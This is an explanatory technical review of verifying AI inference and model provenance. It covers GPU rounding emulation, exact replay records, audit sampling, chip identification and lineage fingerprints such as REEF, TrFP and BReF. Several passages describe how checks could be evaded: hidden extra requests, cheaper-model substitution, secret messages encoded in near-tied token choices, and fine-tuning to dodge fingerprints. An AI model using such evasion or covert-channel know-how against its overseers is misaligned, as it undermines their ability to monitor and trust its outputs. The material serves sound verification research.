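If the provider keeps its ordinary kernels, the verifier has to reproduce their rounding. The easiest way is to use the same type of GPU. A verifier without one can simulate it on a CPU, but must first find out how the GPU's tensor cores add numbers. Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, works this out using calculations whose results reveal the steps of the addition.

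One test measures the precision of the addition by having the tensor core calculate

1 − 1 + 2^−c

The exact answer is 2^−c, but the circuit loses the small number during alignment unless it keeps enough bits. Ampere chips such as the A100 kept 2^−24 but lost 2^−25. Hopper chips such as the H100 keep one more bit.

Another test uses 1.5 × 2^−25 as the small number. This is closer to 2^−24 than to 0, so ordinary rounding would give 2^−24. The Ampere chip returned 0, which shows that it cuts off the extra bits.

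A third test shows which numbers the circuit adds together in one step. Badash and colleagues choose some of the 16 products, set them to large positive and negative values that cancel, and set everything else to tiny values. If the circuit adds the large values in a separate step first, they cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the result is the same as if the large values had been zero. If it adds large and tiny values together, the tiny ones are lost. They tried every possible group, including those that contain the running total, and found that Ampere adds eight products in one step and Hopper adds 16.

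Their simulator reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices bit for bit. Badash and colleagues write that a verifier only needs to know which GPU the provider used. That is true for blocks this small, but a language model multiplies much larger matrices, so the verifier also needs to know how the software divides them into blocks and in what order it adds the results. Hawkeye doesn't cover attention.

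### An emulator for a complete model

Cankaya's emulator, written in C and Python, adds the missing parts and calculates every intermediate number of a transformer on a CPU. Its model of the tensor cores builds on measurements similar to Hawkeye's. For an A100, it aligns the products in a 26-bit window, cuts off everything below the window, adds the rest as integers and shortens the result to fp32. It aligns the running total along with the products, so it has to process the blocks in the same order as the GPU.

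Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU's exponential unit and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table, then recorded reciprocals and square roots in the same way. The verifier can look up these results without having the GPU.

Emulation also requires knowing which kernel the software chose. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, selects a kernel based on the shape of the matrices, but Cankaya found no obvious rule. The emulator therefore looks up the kernel for each shape in a catalogue specific to the chip. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only a few megabytes, and each listed kernel adds numbers in one of four orders.

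The emulator has to match even small decisions by the compiler. In FlashAttention, NVIDIA's compiler merges one multiplication and one addition into a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. The emulator must also use NVIDIA's versions of sine and cosine when it encodes token positions, because the CPU's versions sometimes differ in the last bits.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens on an A100, it reproduced about 71 million intermediate numbers with no differences. It also reproduced the feed-forward block exactly on an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100. A run through all 36 layers matched an A100 on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

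Most of these comparisons used CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA library that lets the user choose the kernel. With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS, except on short inputs on the H100. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the entries in one matrix product differed because cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel from the nvjet family. The results matched at 250 tokens and above.

The emulator doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest current models. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no operation that the emulator lacks, so adding support seems feasible. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA chips, although other researchers have measured AMD's matrix units in a similar way. A more important gap may be that the published tests seem to cover only prefill. They vary the length of the input but not the batch size, which matters most in decode.

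### What the provider has to record

If the kernels use no atomic additions, Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce a run exactly from five facts:

1. the GPU model
2. the exact weights in the format the provider used
3. the way the provider divided the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
4. the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every step.

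A server that mixes prefill and decode in one pass must also record each request's phase and length. The first four facts rarely change, and the batch size is one whole number per step, so keeping the record adds almost no overhead. The verifier also needs the text, and it needs the sampling settings to check the choice of tokens.

The provider can hash a single hidden state, such as the last layer's hidden state for the last token of a long text, instead of storing all of them. A change almost anywhere in the computation should alter this hash.

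Cankaya is mainly concerned that a company or country that has agreed to limit its AI work might secretly run extra requests alongside the reported ones. These would increase the batch size and usually change the last bits of the reported results. Some extra requests would go undetected, because some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results. Batch-invariant kernels would hide every extra request, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

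Exact checks with ordinary kernels can also catch a provider that writes an answer with a model that takes less compute, then runs it through the correct model in a single prefill pass. Prefill and decode usually round differently, so the hash would normally be wrong. To get the right one, the provider would have to feed the answer to the correct model token by token, which takes as much compute as generating it honestly. For the same reason, a verifier on a GPU has to repeat the decode steps and can't use the faster prefill replay.

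### How many answers to check

Random checks can keep the verifier's work manageable. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that all 3,200 are correct is 0.999^3200, or about 0.04, so the verifier finds at least one false record with probability 0.96. If the provider falsifies only 0.01%, the verifier needs 32,000 checks for the same probability. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the number checked.

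An exact check suits such large audits because rounding can't cause false alarms. But random checks are still unlikely to catch a single false answer. If one of a million records is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. Cankaya's 3,200 samples come from 50 batches of 64 requests. If a provider falsifies entire batches, the verifier effectively makes only 50 checks, and its chance of catching a falsification rate of 0.1% falls to about 5%. The verifier would do better to sample one request from each of 3,200 batches. An emulator could check these without much extra work, because it needs the number of other requests in each batch but not their contents.

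Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which three large server CPUs could perform in a day. Emulating the GPU's rounding multiplies the work by at least 10, so about 30 CPUs would be needed. A larger case, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would need 275 CPUs without the emulation, assuming they run at their full theoretical speed. At 60% of that speed, which Cankaya assumes for the smaller case, it would need about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 if emulation multiplies the work by 10.

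Even this may be optimistic. On an Apple M4 Pro, Hawkeye takes about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, or less than 3 billion operations per second. At that speed, even the smaller case would need about 16,000 M4 Pros. Badash and colleagues haven't optimised their simulator, so a better one could be far faster, but nobody has yet demonstrated a tenfold speedup. For regular checks, using the same GPUs as the provider is probably much cheaper, and the simulator is more useful for settling disputes.

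### Recognising a chip by its rounding

If different chips round differently, a verifier can also use the differences to find out which chip the provider used. In Cankaya's test with Qwen2.5-7B, seven types of NVIDIA card processed the same prompt of 1,134 tokens. The cards fell into four groups, with identical hidden states within each group. The table shows the Euclidean distances between the groups.

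| | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 0.496 | | |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 |

A verifier with one card from each group could therefore identify the provider's group by finding which card reproduces the provider's hidden states exactly. The verifier would need to use the same software, batch size and input as the provider. If an H100 and an H200 always return the same bits, this method can't distinguish them, however many prompts the verifier tries.

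The idea of identifying hardware this way goes back to Schlögl and colleagues, who found in 2021 that different processors leave characteristic traces in the output of neural networks. They searched for inputs on the boundary between two categories, such as an image that one processor classifies as a cat and another as a dog because the processors round differently. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method distinguished four CPU models, but that the part that worked remotely succeeded in only 28.25% of cases on a standard image set.

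Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to GPUs and language models. Boundary inputs worked for images but not for language models, because text consists of separate tokens and can't be adjusted in tiny steps, so for language models they used the logits. They asked the model to write random words, so that many tokens were about equally likely, and collected the highest logits at each position. They split each logit into its sign, exponent and mantissa and trained a classifier on these to recognise the chip. The classifier relies on statistical patterns, such as bits that are set more often on one chip than on another, so it doesn't need to reproduce any particular answer exactly.

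When Zhang and colleagues knew the model and could run it on the candidate hardware themselves, they identified the GPU with 83.9–100% accuracy in tests that included image models. Without access to the weights, their accuracy was at most three times that of guessing, which would be 75% with four candidates but only 30% with ten. Most customers of closed models don't have the weights, so for them the method can raise suspicions about a provider's hardware but can't settle them.

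Both methods failed to distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, two cards of the same generation with very similar circuits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two perform the calculations the same way. As with the H100 and the H200, a customer who pays for the more expensive card can't confirm from the results that the provider used it.

These classifiers use logits or predicted categories, not hidden states. Hidden states should reveal at least as much about the calculations before the output head, but the direct evidence is mostly limited to Cankaya's comparison, which used one model and one prompt. Using hidden states would also make deception harder. A provider could confuse a statistical classifier by adding a little noise to its logits, but to match an exact hash of hidden states from another chip, it would have to emulate that chip's rounding.

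Identifying software settings is harder if the verifier uses a different chip from the provider. In Cankaya's cross-chip tests, changing the batch size or the number of GPUs, or switching off the Marlin kernel, produced no difference beyond the one between the chips. A verifier can detect these settings only by removing the chip's effect, using either the same hardware or an exact emulation of it.

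### Whether exact checks can replace statistical ones

Karvonen and colleagues expect deployments with mixed hardware and software to need statistical checks. They assume the provider agrees on the model, number format and sampling settings, but may use different chips and software from one request to the next. The verifier doesn't need to know which ones. Averaging can reveal the most likely problems, which are mistakes and attempts to save money.

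Cankaya considers a provider willing to put effort into hiding something. It could, for instance, send secret messages by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely. A statistical check can limit how much information gets through but can't stop all of it, because every tolerated difference leaves some choice. An exact check of the hidden states and the sampling would remove that choice. Cankaya therefore assumes a provider obliged to disclose its hardware, weights and software, log every batch size and avoid atomic additions.

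A false record of these facts would normally produce a mismatch, so the check doesn't rely on the provider's honesty. It does require complete records, so an honest provider that loses part of its log or forgets to report a software update will also fail.

The experiments support Cankaya's claim that GPU inference is repeatable under known conditions. They don't yet show that a provider can record those conditions for every request on a large service, or that an emulator can reproduce a mixture-of-experts model's decode computations when batches constantly change. Exact checks seem most realistic for a company that monitors its own servers or an inspector with legal powers. A commercial provider's customer can't normally get the records and will have to compare results within a tolerance.

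A provider can also supply a hash and a short activation fingerprint of the same hidden states. If the hashes match, the verifier doesn't need to compare the fingerprints. If the hashes differ, the distance between the fingerprints can help distinguish an unreported driver update from a different model.

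## Recognising models derived from one another

Hashes and activation fingerprints test whether a provider ran particular weights in an agreed way. An investigator may instead want to know where the weights came from, because companies that release weights often attach licence conditions, and some developers have presented a model as their own when they had only fine-tuned or repackaged someone else's. A model is derived from another if its developer started from the other model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing them. It is unrelated if the developer trained it from random weights, even if the architectures are identical.

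A provider that promised to run a model in bf16 but runs a 4-bit copy has broken the agreement, and Karvonen and colleagues could detect this within a few tokens. A lineage check must still accept the copy as derived from the original, because its weights are the original weights rounded to lower precision.

| Compared with the original model | Check of a promised configuration | Lineage check |
|---|---|---|
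| Same weights, different batch size | accept | accept |
| 4-bit copy | reject | accept |
| Fine-tuned version | reject | accept |
| Unrelated model | reject | reject |

Both checks can use the same hidden states, but a lineage fingerprint needs a different measure because it has to tolerate changes far larger than rounding errors, including deliberate attempts to disguise the model. For example, a developer can reorder the 4,096 entries of every hidden state and rearrange the weights to match without changing the model's answers. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR compare activations by position, so they would find no match after such a reordering.

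### Centred kernel alignment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, get around this by looking at how a model's hidden states for different prompts relate to one another. The investigator runs the same m prompts through both models and takes one hidden state per prompt from each. For each model, the investigator subtracts the average hidden state and then calculates the dot product of every pair of hidden states. This gives two tables, K and L, with m rows and m columns each. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

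CKA = Σ K(i,j) · L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²)

The sums run over all pairs of prompts i and j, including each prompt paired with itself. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional.

A toy case with three prompts shows what this does. The average hidden state of each model is already zero.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2, 0) | (2, 0) |
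| 3 | (−1, −1) | (2, −2, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Model B's hidden states are model A's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, with a third activation that is always 0. The individual activations look nothing like A's, but the dot products are closely related. The dot product of prompts 1 and 2 is −2 in A and −8 in B, and that of prompt 1 with itself is 4 in A and 16 in B. Every dot product in B is four times its value in A, so the CKA is exactly 1.

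Rotation never changes a dot product, and reordering the activations is just a rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection, which also preserves dot products. Scaling all hidden states by the same factor cancels out in the formula. The models can also have different widths, because the size of the tables depends only on the number of prompts. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that if training merely rotated the hidden states, CKA would stay near 1 however much the individual vectors changed.

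Model C has the same hidden states as model A, except that those for prompts 1 and 2 are swapped, so it relates the prompts to one another differently. Its CKA with model A is still 28/40, or 0.7. Of the 28 in the numerator, 20 come from pairing each prompt with itself, and these pairs don't measure how different prompts relate. A similar result occurs in real models.

### How REEF performed in its own tests

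Zhang and colleagues took Llama 2 7B as the original and ran 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, through the models. The derived models, which included Code Llama and a 4-bit copy, had an average CKA of 0.9585 with the original. Unrelated models such as Mistral 7B averaged 0.2361. These averages cover many combinations of layers, but layer 18 alone was enough to separate the two groups, with figures of 0.9973 and 0.2223.

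Even heavy further training barely lowered the CKA score. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 7B by way of Code Llama, still scored 0.9962 after training on about 700 billion more tokens, a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

In tests with 10 to 1,000 samples, most scores settled after 200 to 300. Derived models scored close to 1 throughout, while the scores of unrelated models started above 0.2 and gradually fell below it as the number of samples grew.

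The REEF paper tested whether a developer could evade detection by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-1.3B, with an added penalty for resembling the original. The penalty didn't reduce the similarity as long as the model was also learning its task. When the model was trained for dissimilarity alone, it answered every prompt with "and and and". This is weak evidence that REEF is hard to evade, because the penalty was based on the logits, whereas REEF compares hidden states.

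Among the other results, the scores for three models merged into FuseChat match those for three pruned versions of Llama 2 to four decimal places, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

A later rerun also gave much lower scores for pruned models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.57 for Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, a pruned and retrained version of Llama 2 7B, where the REEF paper reported 0.97. For a chat version of the same model, the score was 0.42 instead of 0.97. Comparing weights directly also worked better in the rerun than the REEF paper suggests. For WizardMath 7B, the weight similarity was 0.9996 in the rerun and 0.025 in the original, perhaps because the rerun lined up the corresponding weights more carefully.

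### Unrelated models that look alike

Tang and colleagues raise two more basic objections to using CKA for lineage. One is that CKA is statistically biased. They generated two independent sets of random numbers, each standing in for 200 hidden states of 8,192 activations, and still got a CKA of 0.976.

Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to each other. Their dot products are small compared with the dot product of each vector with itself, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and little elsewhere. Two such tables look alike, as in the toy case. For random data with d activations and n samples, the expected score is roughly

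d / (d + n) = 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976

Reducing the bias to 0.1 would take about 74,000 samples. It is smaller for real hidden states, which vary mainly along a limited number of directions, but it may still help explain why the scores of unrelated models in the REEF tests fell as the number of samples rose.

A corrected version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the averages accordingly, gave 0.001 for the same random data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) had already found, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, that shuffling the data so that the samples no longer correspond hardly changes the uncorrected CKA score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding pure noise to hidden states can even raise the uncorrected score.

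The other objection still holds after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, none derived from another, on 200 TruthfulQA samples. The corrected CKA was between 0.61 and 0.80 for every pair, averaging 0.69. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored 0.774. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. A shared architecture therefore accounts for part of the similarity, and training adds to it.

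They attribute the rest to convergence, in which models that learn to predict similar text may come to organise it similarly. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) also use CKA to compare 14 models, and argue that models can have similar representations but reason differently.

To test REEF itself, Tang and colleagues added the instruction-tuned version of each of the seven models. Of the 91 possible pairs among these 14 models, seven were related. Related pairs had an average corrected CKA of 0.801 and unrelated pairs 0.646, but the two ranges overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which counts as unrelated. (Both base models come from Alibaba and may well share training data, but neither started from the other's weights.)

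This is far above the average of 0.24 for unrelated models in the REEF paper. Bias can't account for the whole gap, because the corrected scores are also high. The newer models may share more training data, and the two research groups may have prepared the hidden states differently. Nobody has yet tested which of these matters more.

### Following the changes from layer to layer

Several methods compare models by a more specific trait than overall similarity. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of groups of neurons that tend to fire together. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, the patterns that safety training leaves in a model's hidden states, and reports high accuracy on 76 derived models.

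Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which measures how far each layer moves the hidden state. Their reasoning is that two models can arrive at similar hidden states by different routes, while a derived model inherits its route along with the weights. For the last token of each prompt, let h(l) be the hidden state after layer l, with h(0) as the embedding. TrFP records three numbers per layer:

1. the size of the layer's change relative to its input, |h(l+1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|
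2. the difference between this ratio and the one for the previous layer
3. the total distance from the start, |h(l+1) − h(0)|.

Suppose a hidden state starts at (3, 4), which has length 5. If the first layer adds (3, 4), the relative change is 5/5 = 1 and the distance from the start is 5. If the second layer then subtracts (3, 4) from (6, 8), the relative change is 5/10 = 0.5, which is 0.5 less than at the first layer, and the distance from the start is 0. The relative change, its difference from the previous layer, and the distance from the start depend only on lengths, so reordering the activations doesn't affect them, and they can be compared between models of different widths.

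For each layer, the investigator subtracts the average over all prompts, so that only the differences between prompts remain, and puts the three numbers on a common scale. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' sets of three numbers, averaged over prompts and layers. If one model has more layers, the investigator pairs layers at the same relative depth. With 200 prompts, the fingerprint of Llama 2 7B takes up about 77 kilobytes.

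The main test used 56 models, eight from each of the same seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, distilled and quantized versions. Tang and colleagues compared 14 of them with all the others, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They classified a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5.

| Method | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected |
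|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| Weights, invariant terms | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |

The method in the last row compares weight-matrix products that reordering doesn't change. It separated most pairs even more clearly than TrFP but missed some related pairs.

REEF rejected 0% of the unrelated pairs because they all scored above the 0.5 threshold. A higher threshold would have rejected many of them, so the 0% understates REEF's performance. TrFP's perfect result comes from only seven model families, and many of the 770 pairs involve the same models, so they provide less evidence than 770 independent pairs would.

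In a separate test on quantized copies of three models, TrFP's average score was 0.88. That is well above the threshold, as it should be for derived models, but below the 0.9995 for Llemma after 700 billion tokens of further training. The original models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but quantization seems to lower TrFP's score more than extensive retraining does, even though it usually changes a model's behaviour less.

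TrFP's resistance to evasion depends on the owner keeping the prompts secret. Tang and colleagues simulated a developer who knows the method and fine-tunes a copied model to lower its score. The score fell almost to −1 on the developer's own prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private prompts. An owner who has to publish the prompts to prove a claim would presumably need new ones for the next case.

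### Finding the parent among close relatives

Identifying the exact model that a developer started from is harder. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) assembled 34 models and ranked up to 19 candidate parents for each of the 22 that have a documented parent. Six of the 22 are quantized copies. For example, the correct parent of a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the base model Qwen2.5-7B counts as wrong.

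Zeng and colleagues ran REEF on this collection as a baseline. It ranked the correct parent first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. It separated parents from models of other families with an AUC of 0.968. REEF is quite good at finding the right family but less good at identifying the right model within it.

Their version of REEF also divides each activation by its standard deviation across the prompts, which stops a few very large activations from dominating the score. Reordering the activations still doesn't change the score, but some rotations now do.

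REEF did less well in another independent test. In *SELF*, Zhang and Zheng (2025) ran it on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages. Its AUC was 0.878, and it recognised 62.7% of the derived models at a false alarm rate of 1%. Their own method, which compares weights, recognised 97.9%. An investigator who has the suspect model's weights should therefore compare weights as well as hidden states.

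Zeng and colleagues propose BReF, a method that needs neither weights nor hidden states. It applies 13 small edits, such as adding a space or replacing "Answer:" with "Label:", to each of 971 multiple-choice questions. For each edit, it records the change in the log probability of each answer, A, B, C and D. If an extra space raises the probability of A from 40% to 50%, the entry is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Each question yields 13 × 4 = 52 numbers. BReF then selects the 25 questions for which these changes are largest in both of the models being compared, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' changes.

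It ranked the correct parent first in all 22 cases, including the six quantized copies, when using 25 questions. The score fell to 21 of 22 with 20 questions, to 20 of 22 with 30, and to between 18 and 20 of 22 when the researchers changed the order of the answer options.

CKA, TrFP and BReF are symmetric, meaning they give the same score whichever model comes first, so they can't show which developer copied from the other or whether both started from a third model. Zeng and colleagues advise combining such scores with release dates, licences and documentation, and don't regard a score as proof of ownership.

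REEF and TrFP also need the suspect model's hidden states, so they work best when its weights are public. A company that keeps the weights secret and supplies the hidden states itself could supply those of another model.

### Whether rounding errors matter

None of these lineage studies reports how the score for the same two models changes between GPUs, but two other measurements indicate roughly how large the effect is.

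*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. It also calculated CKA between runs of the same model that differed in batch size or number format, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. Changing the batch size in bf16 typically altered the hidden states at the last prompt token by about 1% or less. CKA was at least 0.995 in every comparison, and the median for batch-size changes in bf16 was between 0.9988 and 0.9999, depending on the model.

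Tang and colleagues made the other measurement by reordering the weights of two models and comparing each reordered model with its original. Without rounding, the scores would have been exactly 1. In bf16, REEF gave at least 0.9998 and TrFP about 0.997. Reordering the weights changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, so rounding is the likely cause of the difference.

Both effects are tiny compared with the gap between related and unrelated pairs, which is 0.155 in corrected CKA and 0.64 in TrFP. That comparison isn't quite enough, because a lineage check compares two different models. CKA is a cosine, so 0.995 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees. In the worst case, turning one table by that angle could move a score of 0.68 down to 0.60 or up to 0.75. But there is no reason to expect rounding errors to point toward or away from another model. If they are unrelated to it, the score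 is just multiplied by 0.995, which lowers it from 0.68 to about 0.677.

Rounding should therefore rarely change a conclusion, except in near-ties such as the 0.674 and 0.685 for Qwen3-1.7B. This is an inference from dense models on a few types of GPU. Khatri's design doesn't isolate the effect of the GPU, and Cankaya found differences of up to 5% between software versions. CKA's shortfall from 1 grows roughly with the square of the difference, so going from 1% to 5% might lower a CKA of 0.9999 to about 0.9975. The effect could be larger in mixture-of-experts models, where rounding can send a token to different experts, but nobody seems to have measured it.

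Rounding matters much more if the models write their own text. Khatri let each model continue from the prompt at temperature zero. By the 20th token, changing the batch size in bf16 had led to a different token in 25% of cases, and the median CKA between runs of the same model had dropped to 0.64. That is about the average for unrelated models in the corrected comparison by Tang and colleagues. An investigator should therefore give both models the same fixed text and compare their hidden states on it, as REEF and TrFP do.
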